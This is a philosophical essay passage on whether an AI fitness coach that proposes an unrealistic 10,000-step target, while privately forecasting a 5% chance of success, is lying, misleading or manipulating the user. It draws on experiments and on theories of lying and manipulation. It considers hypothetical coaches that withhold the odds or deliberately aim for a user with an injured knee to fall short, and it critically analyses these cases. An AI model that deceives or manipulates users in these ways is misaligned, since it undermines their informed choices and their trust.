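Optimism can also make people careless. In a 2002 experiment by Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues, students whose confidence the researchers had raised made more mistakes in a logic game.

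### Placebos given openly

Placebos can work even when people know they are taking them, though doctors used to think that patients had to mistake them for real medicine. In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave placebo pills to some patients with irritable bowel syndrome, told them that the pills were inert, and explained that placebos had helped people in earlier studies. After three weeks, 59% of these patients reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who got no pills. In 2019 Bryan Saunders and colleagues gave trained female cyclists capsules that they described as placebos, and the cyclists rode one kilometre about 0.8 seconds faster than without them.

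A coach does something similar by saying, "Aim for 10,000; you will probably fall short, but aiming there should get you further." The coach admits that the target is probably out of reach and says that it may help anyway.

The analogy is limited, though. An open placebo still comes with a hopeful message about the result the patient wants, whereas the coach tells users they will probably miss their target. Patients who receive no pills also know that they are missing out, which may make them report less improvement. In 2025, Johannes Fendel and colleagues pooled trials of open placebos and found much larger effects on what people reported than on objective measurements, and a step count is an objective measurement. Open placebos show that people can respond to something without false beliefs about what it is, but not whether a user will walk further towards a number they expect to miss.

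### The experiment that would settle it

The ideal experiment would randomly assign people who walk about 6,000 steps a day to one of four arms:

- An accurate target of 7,000.
- A target of 10,000 without comment.
- A target of 10,000 with the 5% chance disclosed.
- A target of 10,000 with a false claim that most people like them reach it.

If the second and third groups walk equally far, and both walk further than the first, the target works by directing effort, and the coach should disclose the odds. If only the second group walks further than the first, the benefit depends on not knowing the odds. If the third group falls between the other two, its lead over the first shows how much of the benefit an honest coach can keep. The third group might even do best in the long run if people who expect to fall short are less upset when they do.

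Existing studies cover only some of the comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No comment and accurate target | Whether the high target helps | Step trials, mostly with targets that people had a better chance of reaching |
| Odds disclosed and accurate target | The gain available to an honest coach | Matta and colleagues: about 2 watts, not significant |
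| No comment and odds disclosed | The cost of disclosure | None of the studies here |
| False claim and odds disclosed | What a lie adds to the honest version | Jones and colleagues and Matta and colleagues: no significant difference; Taylor and Smith: a possible gain in the run |
| False claim and no comment | What a lie adds to silence | None of the studies here |

The missing comparison between silence and disclosure is the most important one for AI coaches, because many companies might leave out the odds, though few would consider lying outright. Chapman and colleagues, Gary and colleagues, and Schweitzer and colleagues all gave some people very hard goals in earlier experiments, but none had a group that knew the odds, so their results can't supply this comparison.

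The ideal experiment wouldn't have to be very large. The results in Zahrt and colleagues' study imply that the change in a person's average daily steps has a standard deviation of roughly 1,700. With that much variation, about 70 people in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the full gain of 800 steps, and about 280 in each arm would give the same chance of detecting a loss of half that gain. A real three-month trial would need more people, because walking would probably vary more over that time and some participants would drop out.

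Researchers should also ask participants what they think their chances are. People who can see months of their own step counts may already guess that 10,000 is out of reach, in which case disclosure would change little. The trial should keep measuring steps after people stop opening the app, or it will miss users who quit because of the target. The arm with the false claim would require deceiving people or getting their consent to being misled. Researchers could drop it and still answer the coach's question with the other three arms.

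### Could disclosure destroy the effect?

There is a serious argument that disclosing a target's difficulty would weaken commitment to it, because it is hard to stay committed to a target with a 5% chance of success. Forrester's formula for goal commitment gives a commitment of 0.45 for the coach's forecast of 7,800. If disclosure lowered that to 0.25, the unrealistic target would lose its whole advantage over the accurate one.

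Experiments on confidence make such a drop plausible. In 1979 Robert Weinberg and colleagues had people compete in a leg-endurance test against an opponent who was secretly working for the researchers. People who believed the opponent had a knee injury lasted longer than those who believed they faced a trained athlete, even after losing the first round. A user who misses the target most days may likewise need confidence to keep going.

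One reply is that people can perform well with little confidence. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, riders facing the faster opponent were about eight percentage points less confident of keeping up their pace than when they rode alone, but they still rode faster. In 2013, Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo pooled studies that measured the same people repeatedly and reported that past performance affects confidence more than confidence affects future performance. If so, the user's first few weeks of walking should matter more than what the coach says about the odds.

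A better reply is that the coach can give the user something else to be confident about. The chance of averaging 10,000 steps is 5%, but the coach also expects the user to walk 30% more than now. It can truthfully say, "I expect you to get to about 7,800, and aiming for 10,000 is how I think you'll do it." This discloses the difficulty without suggesting that effort is pointless. The coach would first need evidence that aiming for 10,000 gets users to about 7,800 even when they know the odds. If those users stopped at 7,000, it would have no reason to propose 10,000 to them.

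If users walk less because they learn their true chances, then at least part of the original gain came from believing their chances were better. The argument against disclosure is therefore also a problem for a coach that says nothing. But the drop could also have an innocent explanation, since users may try less hard when a low estimate sounds as if the coach has given up on them. In that case, the coach could recover some of the loss with better wording.

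A false belief would also have to last. The cyclists raced for between six and 27 minutes and had no chance to check what the researchers had told them. A user with a step counter gets new evidence every day for three months. By the second or third week at 7,500 steps, they will probably have realized that they are unlikely to reach 10,000, and if the coach had told them otherwise, they would then be harder to persuade of anything else.

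## Whether proposing a goal asserts anything

The simplest defence of an unrealistic target is that the coach has only given an instruction. In full, the argument is:

1. To lie, a speaker must assert something they believe to be false.
2. "Aim for 10,000" is a directive, and a directive doesn't assert anything.
3. So a coach that says "aim for 10,000" doesn't lie, whatever it believes about the user's chances.

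The conclusion follows from the premises, but it rules out only lying, not misleading. The premises also need checking, because some philosophers think people can lie without asserting anything directly, and an instruction can convey much more than its literal meaning.

### Do lies have to be assertions?

The philosopher Andreas Stokke defends the first premise. Marsili (2021), in *Lies, Common Ground and Performative Utterances*, sets out Stokke's definition, under which people lie when they say something they believe to be false and thereby propose to make it common ground, meaning something that everyone in the conversation accepts. Stokke drops the traditional requirement that liars intend to deceive. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he does so because some lies fool nobody, such as when a *Godfather* character denies in court that he ever knew a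 godfather, after saying the opposite in a written statement. But Stokke still requires liars to make a statement, and he argues in his chapter *Communicating Attitudes* that nobody can lie with an imperative, a question or an exclamation.

Marsili agrees about commands. If someone says "I command you to clean the toilet" without believing that you will do it, or without wanting you to, the command may be deceptive but is not a lie. But Marsili's earlier paper, *Lying by promising* (2016), argues that a promise is a lie if the speaker intends to break it or believes they will, and most ordinary people agree. "I'll get you to 10,000" is a promise, even if it sounds like encouragement, so a coach that says it while putting the chance at 5% is lying.

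Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues found in *Can a Question Be a Lie* that ordinary people call a question a lie if it presupposes something that the speaker believes to be false and wants to convey. "How will you celebrate when you reach 10,000?" is such a question if the coach believes the user won't reach 10,000. The instruction "When you reach 10,000, move up to 12,000" has the same presupposition, though Viebahn and colleagues tested only questions. Stokke would say that in both cases the coach is misleading the user, not lying.

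"Aim for 10,000" doesn't presuppose that the user will get there, so the first premise holds for the bare instruction. But one of Marsili's examples suggests how a coach could move from that harmless instruction to a message that does presuppose success. After Adolf orders Beatrice to clean the toilet, Carol, who also outranks Beatrice, can say "when you clean the toilet, you should use this tiny sponge", as if the cleaning were already settled. Marsili uses this example to show that Stokke's definition would wrongly count some orders as lies. For a coach, the danger is in later messages. "Aim for 10,000" settles only that the user will aim for it, but an app that builds next month's plan on this month's target may still write "when you get to 10,000", without anyone at the company having decided to mislead users.

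### What an instruction conveys

In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle listed the conditions for making a proper request:

- The request is about something the hearer could do in the future.
- The hearer is able to do it, and the speaker believes this. It also isn't obvious that the hearer would do it anyway. Searle calls these preparatory conditions.
- The speaker wants the hearer to do it. This is the sincerity condition.
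- The request counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

According to Searle, someone who makes a request expresses a desire for the hearer to do something and implies that certain preparatory conditions hold, including that the hearer is able to do it. A coach that says "reach 10,000" therefore implies that it thinks the user can. A directive can't itself be false, because it is meant to get someone to act, not to describe the world, but it can still give the user a false belief through what it implies.

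However, being able to do something is a low bar. Most healthy people who average 6,000 steps could walk 10,000 on a free Saturday, and most could probably average 10,000 for three months if they put it ahead of other things. They usually don't, because they have work, it rains, or they would rather do something else. The coach's 5% is largely a forecast of what the user will choose, so the coach can believe that the user is able to reach 10,000 and still expect them to miss it. The bar is even lower if the coach says "Aim for 10,000", because a user who tries and ends up at 7,800 has done what the coach asked.

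Users will generally infer more than this. They know that the coach has months of their records and could have proposed any number. They assume it had a reason for choosing 10,000, and the obvious reason is that they have a decent chance of reaching it. This is an implicature, which hearers work out by assuming that the speaker is trying to be helpful. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. In the *Notre Dame* review's example, someone asked about a party says "I have to work", which suggests that they aren't going, but they can add that they might go anyway. Similarly, "Aim for 10,000, though you'll almost certainly fall short" may surprise the user, but it isn't a contradiction. The coach therefore implies, but doesn't assert, that the target is attainable, so the second premise still stands.

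Some instructions are harder to combine with a doubt. Mandelkern (2019), in *Practical Moore Sentences*, points out that "close the door, but you might not" sounds wrong, while "you should close the door, but you might not" sounds fine. Yet a person can reasonably give an order while doubting that the hearer will obey. In his example, a teacher can order a student who always procrastinates to hand in her paper on time, then quietly tell a teaching assistant that the student may not. Saying both things to the student together sounds odd. Mandelkern's explanation is that people who give an order have to act towards the hearer as if they believe the hearer will obey.

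If he is right, a coach that says "reach 10,000" will sound awkward when it adds the odds of success. "Aim for 10,000, but you might not reach it" avoids the problem because it tells the user only to aim for 10,000, and the doubt is about reaching it.

Mandelkern's explanation also suggests a defence of the coach. If everyone who gives an order has to sound confident, users shouldn't mistake the confidence for a forecast. In another of his examples, a man shouts "let me go!" at kidnappers who are carrying him away, and nobody concludes that he expects them to obey. But the kidnappers know his chances as well as he does, whereas the user hasn't seen the coach's forecast and may be relying on the coach's choice of target as the best available clue to it.

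### What the coach wants

Under Searle's sincerity condition, a speaker who gives an honest instruction must want it carried out. Stokke similarly thinks that an imperative communicates something about the speaker's state of mind, and that it is insincere if the speaker isn't in that state. So does a coach that sets a goal of 10,000 steps but expects 7,800 want the user to reach 10,000, or only to try?

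A coach can want the user to reach a goal that it doesn't expect them to reach. People often want things they don't expect, as when supporters shout "win!" at a team they expect to lose. For software, we can judge what it wants by what its developers reward. A coach rewarded for the user's steps would score higher if the user reached 10,000 than if the user stopped at 7,800, so its instruction to walk 10,000 is sincere by Searle's and Stokke's standards.

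A coach could also prefer the user to fail. Suppose the user is recovering from a knee injury, and the coach calculates that 7,800 steps would be ideal and 10,000 would be risky. It says "reach 10,000" because it expects the user to fall short by the right amount. This coach communicates a wish it doesn't have, and it endangers the users who try hardest. A company would have a similar conflict if it earned more from users who kept missing their targets.

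In *Authentic Speech and Insincerity*, Unnsteinsson rejects this account of sincerity, arguing that it treats assertions and instructions differently for no good reason. Someone who makes a sincere assertion already has the belief they want the hearer to form. An instruction is supposed to produce an intention, but the speaker can't have the hearer's intention, because one person's intention to go home can't make another person go home. Searle and Stokke instead judge an instruction's sincerity by whether the speaker wants the hearer to act, which is a different attitude from the intention the instruction is meant to produce.

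Unnsteinsson thinks people can give insincere instructions only to themselves. His example is a skydiver who tells himself "Jump!" at the door of the plane but has no intention of jumping. An instruction to someone else is genuine if the speaker means the hearer to form the intention to follow it, and fake otherwise. A man tied to a chair who tells burglars "Take the money! What do I care!" is not trying to get them to take it, so his instruction is fake.

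The step coach's instruction is genuine by this test, because the high target is supposed to work by making the user try to reach it. But the instruction to the user with the bad knee is genuine too, because that coach also wants the user to intend to reach 10,000 steps, even though it doesn't want the user to succeed. Unnsteinsson could say that this coach is dishonest in some other way. Still, people who follow a coach's instruction normally trust that the coach would be pleased if they succeeded, and Searle's condition better explains what is wrong when the coach wouldn't be pleased.

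"Let's aim for 10,000" is addressed to both the user and the coach. Unnsteinsson leaves such cases aside, but if people can be insincere in instructing themselves, the coach could be insincere in the part addressed to itself. For example, a coach that says this and then schedules walks totaling 7,800 steps for the user is not aiming for 10,000.

Much of what a coach says is closer to advice than to a request, and Searle gave advice a different sincerity condition. The speaker must believe that following the advice would benefit the hearer. A coach can therefore sincerely advise a user to aim for 10,000 steps even if it is sure they will miss, provided it thinks the attempt will leave them better off. A coach that has estimated only the extra steps, and not the effect of three months of falling short, may have no view on whether the user will be better off.

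### Reaching and trying

The coach can avoid some of these problems by asking the user to try for 10,000 rather than to reach it. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, examine the same difference in promises. In one example, a young girl begs her mother, an Olympic luger, to promise her the gold medal. The mother answers, "I can't promise you I'll win, but I promise to try." She is fully committed, but she knows that winning doesn't depend only on her. D'Cruz and Kalef argue that someone who makes a plain promise conveys that they have the power to keep it, while someone who promises to try warns of a significant chance of failure, so that the other person can make other plans.

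They conclude that responsible people don't make a promise when the evidence suggests a significant chance that they will fail to keep it. If so, a coach should not ask "Do you promise to reach 10,000?", because the user, who hasn't seen the evidence, would be making a promise that the coach expects them to break. The coach could instead ask "Will you try for 10,000?", since the user can keep a promise to try.

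D'Cruz and Kalef reply to the philosopher Berislav Marušić, who thinks promises to try are often inadequate. He imagines someone deciding whether to promise to wait for a partner who is going to war, knowing people often break such promises. "I'll try to wait" seems too weak, and it isn't clear what would count as keeping it. D'Cruz and Kalef accept that people can easily make excuses because it is hard to know whether you have tried your utmost. A walker who averages 6,500 steps can always say they tried. "Try for 10,000" may therefore have some of the weakness of "do your best", though it at least gives the walker a number to compare with the 6,500.

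The word "try" can also mislead. D'Cruz and Kalef describe a car salesman who takes a deposit on Friday and will promise only to "try" to hold the car until Monday. This suggests that something might prevent him, when all he has to do is not sell it to someone else. The coach has the opposite problem, because "try for 10,000" understates the difficulty. People also try for things they have an even chance of getting, so the word doesn't indicate that the chance of failure is 95%.

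### The four statements

Whether each of the coach's four possible statements is honest depends partly on what the user already knows:

| Statement | The user doesn't know the odds | Both know the odds |
|---|---|---|
| "You will reach 10,000." | A lie | A lie that fools nobody, or just a cheer |
| "You can reach 10,000." | Usually misleading, and sometimes a lie | Neither |
| "Let's aim for 10,000." | Not a lie, but often misleading | Neither |
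| "Aim for 10,000; you will probably fall short, but aiming there should get you further." | Neither, if the coach has evidence for the last part | Neither, on the same condition |

"You will reach 10,000" is the easiest to judge, although it comes true for one user in twenty. In 2015 Angelo and John Turri argued from experiments with ordinary speakers that a lie must be false, in which case the coach only tries to lie to that user. Szutta reports in *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods* that Alex Wiegmann and colleagues have since criticised those experiments after running their own. Either way, the coach is equally dishonest with all twenty. If the user already knows the odds, Stokke could still call the statement a lie, while Unnsteinsson would say that it isn't really one because the coach isn't trying to make the user believe it. That disagreement matters much less, since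 nobody ends up with a false belief.

"You can reach 10,000" could mean that it isn't impossible or that it is a realistic prospect. On Stokke's theory, what a speaker asserts depends on the question under discussion. If the user has asked whether their doctor's advice allows that much walking, "you can reach 10,000" may be true. If they have asked whether 10,000 is realistic for them, the coach is asserting that it is, and is lying. If nobody has asked anything, the coach says something true, but people don't normally announce that something is barely possible, so the user will take it to mean that 10,000 is realistic.

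Whether "let's aim for 10,000" misleads the user depends on what they have reason to expect. Suppose the coach has spent two months setting adaptive goals, which the user met on about 40% of days, and then proposes an average of 10,000 without comment. The user has learned that this coach's targets are within reach and will assume that this one is too, so the coach misleads them by saying nothing. If the user has instead switched on a setting for very hard targets, with a note that about one person in twenty reaches them, the same words create no false belief.

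A new user who has had no targets before is a harder case, and I think it depends on why the coach leaves out the odds. If the coach predicts that the user would try less hard after hearing them, it is relying on the user to overestimate their chances, which is misleading. That counts against it under rules such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which cover misleading as well as lying. If the coach has good reason to think the user has already guessed that they are unlikely to reach 10,000, it is only being brief.

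The fourth statement is honest about the difficulty, but it makes two factual claims, and either could be wrong. If the chance of falling short is 95%, "almost certainly" would be better than "probably", which a user could take to mean 60%. "Aiming there should get you further" needs evidence from people who knew the odds. A language model could easily write such a sentence without any forecast behind it, because it is the kind of thing coaches say. Even an encouraging disclosure can be what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", meaning speech with no concern for the truth.

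### "Do you think I can do it?"

A user may well respond to any of these statements by asking "do you think I can do it?" The coach can't answer with another instruction, or at least not without dodging the question. If it says "yes", it is asserting something about the user's chances, and with a forecast of 5% it is lying. It has several other options:

- "I believe in you." Paul and Morton, whose work on encouragement comes up below, suggest that this can express a general confidence that someone will find a good path in life. The coach may have that confidence, but the user asked about 10,000 steps and will take this as a yes.
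- "There's only one way to find out." This is untrue, because the coach already has a forecast.
- "I don't give odds." This is honest if the coach says it to everyone. If it refuses only when the odds are bad, users will learn what a refusal means.
- "About one in twenty. But I expect you to get to about 7,800 if you aim for it." This answers the question and still gives the user a reason to carry on.

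Some users would prefer not to know their chances of success. D'Cruz and Kalef accept that people making a decision, rather than a promise that others will rely on, may do well to turn their attention away from evidence that they will fail, because thinking about it can weaken their resolve. A coach can respect this preference by asking at the start whether the user wants forecasts. But a user who declines forecasts hasn't agreed to hear false ones, and if they later ask for the truth, the coach should tell them.

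Developers can test a target by imagining that every user who receives it immediately asks the question. If a truthful and tactful answer would remove the target's benefit, the target isn't much more honest than a false forecast, even if developers call it an instruction.

### When saying it helps make it true

Encouragement can change the odds it describes. Suppose a nervous runner has a 60% chance of finishing a first 5 km race if the coach says nothing, and a 95% chance if it says "you'll finish". The coach can say this honestly, because the relevant odds are those for a runner who has heard the message. But raising the odds isn't enough if success remains unlikely. If "you will reach 10,000" tripled the walker's chance of success, it would still be false 85% of the time.

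A simple formula shows how this limits what the coach can say. Let *q* be the chance of success that the coach states, and *f*(*q*) the user's real chance after hearing it. The stated chance is accurate only if *f*(*q*) = *q*. Suppose, as an invented example, that

*f*(*q*) = 0.03 + 0.4*q*

With this formula, the only accurate forecast the coach can give is 5%, since a user who hears any other figure will have a different chance of success from the one stated. Hearing 90% instead of 5% raises the user's chance from 5% to 39%. That makes success almost eight times as likely, but the forecast is still exaggerated, and most of the people who believe it will fail.

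If confidence had a stronger effect, more than one figure could be accurate. Users who heard 5% might have a 5% chance, and users who heard 80% might have an 80% chance. The coach could then honestly say 80%, and saying 5% would be perverse. This may be possible for short tasks that mainly take nerve, such as jumping off a diving board.

The idea that believing you will succeed can make it true is less plausible when the goal is three months of walking. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) accept that a belief can be justified because holding it makes it true. But they doubt that this does much to help people persevere with difficult long-term goals, because believing that you will succeed is rarely enough to make you succeed.

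### Encouragement against the odds

Good human coaches often tell people they can do things they probably can't, and few of us would call those coaches liars. Morton and Paul offer the beginnings of a defence. They argue that people often give up on hard goals because they lose confidence rather than because they lack willpower. They cite an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker, in which men's usual lead over women on a spatial reasoning test disappeared when everyone had to answer every question. Low confidence had apparently led some people to skip questions they could have answered.

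Morton and Paul think that optimism can be rational. Evidence about a distant goal is often inconclusive, and reasonable people can differ over how much of it they need before they change their minds. Someone who has committed to a goal may therefore demand stronger evidence of failure than a bystander would. Morton and Paul extend this to other people's goals. An adviser whose student has had several papers rejected can point out that referees are sometimes careless and that successful academics have had similar rejections. In *Believing in Others*, they call this "positive spin". They add that a swimmer whose coach cheers from the side of the pool need not be deceived, because he may expect and want her to exaggerate.

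Marušić provides a different defence. In *Agency and Evidence*, he and John Schwenkler ask how people can take evidence into account when they decide what to do without turning the decision into a prediction. Their example is someone who is thinking about running a marathon that allocates places by lottery. Winning a place is a matter of chance, but keeping up the training is up to the runner. In the 3:AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić similarly distinguishes promising the impossible, which is not up to us, from promising something difficult. Averaging 10,000 steps is mostly up to the user, so a coach that says "you have a 5% chance" could seem to treat the user's own choices as a matter of luck.

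This is a good reason for users to say "I'm going to reach 10,000" and mean it as a decision, but it doesn't give the coach the same right. The coach can't make that decision for the user, so when it says "You will reach 10,000", that can only be a forecast. Marušić also thinks we should sometimes trust other people's resolutions despite the statistics, but a user who has just received a proposal hasn't resolved anything yet.

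Timing is a problem for Morton and Paul's defence too. In their account, people who have committed to a goal may demand stronger evidence before concluding that they will fail, but a coach proposes a target before the user has committed. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022), a reply to their paper, argues that they have trouble connecting how people should think before and after they commit. Even if they can solve that problem, their account gives much stronger support to a coach that encourages a struggling user in week six than to one that hides the odds in week one.

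Paul and Morton also say that a supportive friend or coach may use positive spin only without lying or doctoring or withholding evidence, and only if the person has a real chance of success. They say it isn't kind to let someone who can barely run a mile in ten minutes believe they can run a marathon in under three hours. A 5% chance might just count as real, but an AI coach that doesn't share its forecast is withholding evidence. The AI coach also has less room for positive spin. Paul and Morton see the most room for disagreement when a goal has no firm deadline, whereas the coach's target has a three-month deadline and a forecast based on records of similar people.

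Paul and Morton also answer the worry that low odds are disrespectful. In their view, we can wrong friends by assuming that they aren't committed to a goal, but we don't generally wrong them by thinking that they will try and fail. This affects how a coach should state the odds, because "One in twenty people with your starting point get there" is about the difficulty of the task, while "You'll have given up by March" is about the user's character. Paul and Morton think that past behaviour alone usually doesn't justify saying things like the second to a friend.

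The best argument for an outright falsehood comes from emergencies. D'Cruz and Kalef mention a child who will jump from a burning building only if you promise to catch her. You may promise even if the evidence suggests you could miss. If you think you will probably drop her, the promise may be both a lie and the right thing to say. But the child will probably die if she stays. The user of a walking app would lose at most 800 steps a day by hearing the truth, and has time to think about it.

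Paul and Morton suggest that people with ambitious goals do best with some supporters who share their optimism and others who watch for signs of trouble. Most users can find a friend to tell them they'll reach 10,000 steps. The friend probably hasn't seen three months of step counts from thousands of similar walkers, as the coach has, so the coach is better suited to watching for trouble.

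## When setting a goal becomes framing or manipulation

A coach has to choose how to present the facts, as a surgeon does when quoting either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. A user who goes from 6,000 to 7,800 steps a day has covered 45% of the distance to a target of 10,000, or 180% of the distance to a target of 7,000. An app that displays each day's steps as a ring would show it 78% full with the higher target, and 60% full before the user improved at all. All of these figures are accurate, but they give very different impressions of how the user is doing.

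A high target can also act as an anchor, a number that biases later judgements towards it. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a seller who raises the buyer's final offer by asking a high but not outrageous price. A coach could do the same by proposing 10,000 steps to a user who would have chosen 7,500, then settling for 8,500. The anchor also makes ordinary progress look small. If this user now walks 6,000 steps, an extra thousand reaches a target of 7,000 but covers only a quarter of the distance to 10,000.

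Some defenders of nudges, which steer people but leave them free to choose something else, argue that framing can't be manipulative because some frame is unavoidable. The surgeon has to mention one figure first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Even a coach that set no targets would have to show the step count next to something, if only yesterday's count.

Any target will affect how progress looks, but that doesn't entitle a coach to choose a number because it distorts the user's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analogous case. Jones, on his way to a job interview, can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway car, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse bumping the rival out on purpose.

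This reply removes an excuse, but it doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong. Jones did wrong because he made his rival lose the interview, and nobody would mind if he had used the crush to steer a child away from the doors. So it matters why the coach chose the frame and what the frame does to the user. The coach also has a weaker excuse than the surgeon. A patient who hears either of the surgeon's figures has all the information, but a user who hears "let's aim for 10,000" can't work out that the chance of reaching it is 5%. Although the coach has to put some number first, it can still tell the user the odds.

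### One target, five theories

Whether a coach manipulates a user by withholding the odds of reaching a target depends partly on what counts as manipulation. For example, a step-maximising coach might say "let's aim for 10,000" to a new user without mentioning that it puts the chance of success at 5%.

According to Cohen, the most popular view is that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Taken literally, "bypassing" covers things like hypnosis but not the coach's message, which the user can think over and reject. A looser reading covers any influence that isn't an argument, including the anchoring effect of a goal. Cohen objects that this reading would also count smiling at a clerk or dressing smartly for a job interview as manipulation.

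The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more promising version from Massimo Renzo. He thinks manipulators exploit people's reason by interfering with their efforts to respond to the reasons they have. This can happen even when people do the right thing, if the manipulator gets them to do it for the wrong reason. The user may have a good reason to aim for 10,000, because doing so should get them to 7,800. But a user who doesn't know the forecast will probably aim for 10,000 because they think they can reach it. If the coach is counting on that mistake, it is manipulating them by Renzo's standard, even if the walking does them a lot of good.

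In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. An influence can be open even if people don't understand all the psychology behind it, but it mustn't undermine assumptions they can normally rely on. For example, most people can tell that graphic warnings on cigarette packs are meant to put them off smoking. If the alcohol industry turned out to have paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated. Users know that a coach's targets are meant to motivate them, but they normally also assume that the targets are within reach. If the coach relies on that assumption knowing it is wrong, part of its influence is hidden.

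Susser and colleagues discuss a practice at Uber that resembles the coach's. When drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them they were $10 away from making $330, an arbitrary figure. Susser and colleagues judge that this wasn't manipulative, because it was neither hidden nor closely tailored to the driver. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the goals to drivers' upcoming bills. An AI coach is closer to this hypothetical case, since it calculates each target from the user's own records in a way the user can't see.

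Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk also points out that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation whenever someone finds out by luck. On that view, an AI coach could send two users the same message and manipulate only the one who hadn't happened to read an article about its methods. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing between manipulating someone, which has to succeed, and manipulative practices, which a reasonable person would expect to succeed. The coach's practice could be manipulative even if it fails with the user who read the article.

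Robert Noggle's theory treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) argues that beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these norms, as the manipulator understands them. Leaving things out can count as manipulation, as in Noggle's example of a charity that doesn't mention how much of its donations goes on overheads such as large salaries. A coach does much the same if it doesn't mention the odds because it expects the user to overestimate them.

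On Noggle's theory, a target can be manipulative even if the user knows the odds of reaching it. Suppose the coach rates 7,800 steps as an excellent result, but wants the user to feel disappointed every evening because disappointed people walk more the next day. By the coach's own standards, this disappointment is inappropriate, so causing it is manipulative even though the user believes nothing false. Noggle's norm for hope seems too strict, though. He thinks hope is generally appropriate for people who believe that what they want is true or likely, which would rule out hope for patients who know they have a 5% chance of recovery. Many such patients do hope to recover, and few people would call that a mistake.

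Cohen objects that manipulators don't have to lead anyone astray. In his example, Daphne wants Gabby to choose D, while Gabby has no preference between A and D. Daphne persuades her to choose B, then C, then D, with reasonable arguments at each step, and never reveals the plan. A coach could use adaptive goals the same way. If it raised the target by 250 steps a week, a user would go from 6,000 to 10,000 in 16 weeks, and every target along the way could be accurate. A user who had never agreed to 10,000 might still feel manipulated on discovering the plan. Adams and colleagues avoided this problem in their trials by telling everyone about the 10,000-step goal at the start.

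Other philosophers think that pressure can be manipulative. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who agrees to take a drug because the doctor has made it clear they would be upset by a refusal. A single proposal from an app puts little pressure on a user, but a hurt-looking cartoon character that appears after every missed target might put much more. Telling the user the odds of reaching the target doesn't remove this pressure, and unrealistic targets increase it, because a user who averages 7,800 steps will miss 10,000 on most days and can't easily walk enough to make the character go away.

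Klenk's own theory is that manipulation is careless influence. Manipulators want someone to do something and don't care whether their method shows that person any reasons for doing it. This fits the step-maximising coach well, since it may have compared a hundred messages and kept the one that produced the most walking, whether or not users learned anything worth knowing from it. By this standard, the coach would be just as manipulative if the same process had led it to an accurate target of 7,000.

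In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. Developers could ensure that the answer is yes by limiting the software to messages that explain the target and give the odds, then letting it use whichever works best. But Klenk's definition of manipulation is broad. He accepts that parents often manipulate young children and suspects that this is often permissible, so a coach can be manipulative in his sense without doing anything wrong.

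The theories disagree more clearly when the details of the case change:

| Theory | 10,000 with the odds undisclosed | 10,000 with the odds disclosed and nightly reminders of the shortfall | 7,000, chosen only because it produces the most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Hidden influence | Manipulative if users assume targets are within reach | Not manipulative | Probably not manipulative |
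| Trickery | Manipulative if the coach relies on users overestimating their chances | Manipulative if the coach thinks 7,800 is nothing to be disappointed about | Not manipulative |
| Pressure | Not manipulative | Manipulative if the reminders are hard to ignore or turn off | Not manipulative |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulative | Manipulative if the coach would send the reminders whether or not they showed users a reason to walk | Manipulative |

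Susser and colleagues think that manipulators must intend their influence to be hidden, but with software, perhaps nobody intended to hide anything from the coach's users. The software may leave out the odds because trial and error showed that people walk more when it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible views of such systems, including that they don't manipulate anyone and that their designers are to blame for taking too little care to prevent manipulation. Blaming the designers seems right at least once they have seen the results. If they know why the message works better without the odds and decide to keep it, they are hiding the odds on purpose.

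A developer doesn't need to know which theory of manipulation is correct. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that makes people call it manipulative, then asking whether that feature is a problem. A developer can find out what users believe about their chances, turn off the nightly reminders and change how the software chooses its messages.

### Would the target survive an explanation?

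Another approach is to ask whether the coach could explain what it is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) traces this test to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with publicity. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply John Rawls's version to nudges, arguing that a government shouldn't choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens.

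The test for the coach is whether the target would still work, and whether the user would still accept it, if the coach explained its method. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would show whether the target would still work. The two answers can also differ, because a user might resent the target but still walk further, or happily accept it without walking any further.

What the coach explains also matters. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) separates facts about the choice people face, facts about how it affects them, and facts about who arranged it and why. A user who hears "let's aim for 10,000" knows the target, but may not know that high targets make people walk more or that the coach chose this one for that reason.

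De Marco and Douglas also distinguish between being willing to explain a nudge and actually explaining it. A company willing to defend its targets if a journalist asked might satisfy Thaler and Sunstein. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch want governments to tell people about attempts to exploit weaknesses in their decision-making, even if doing so makes the attempts less effective. A coach that already messages its users every day has little excuse for not telling them about such attempts.

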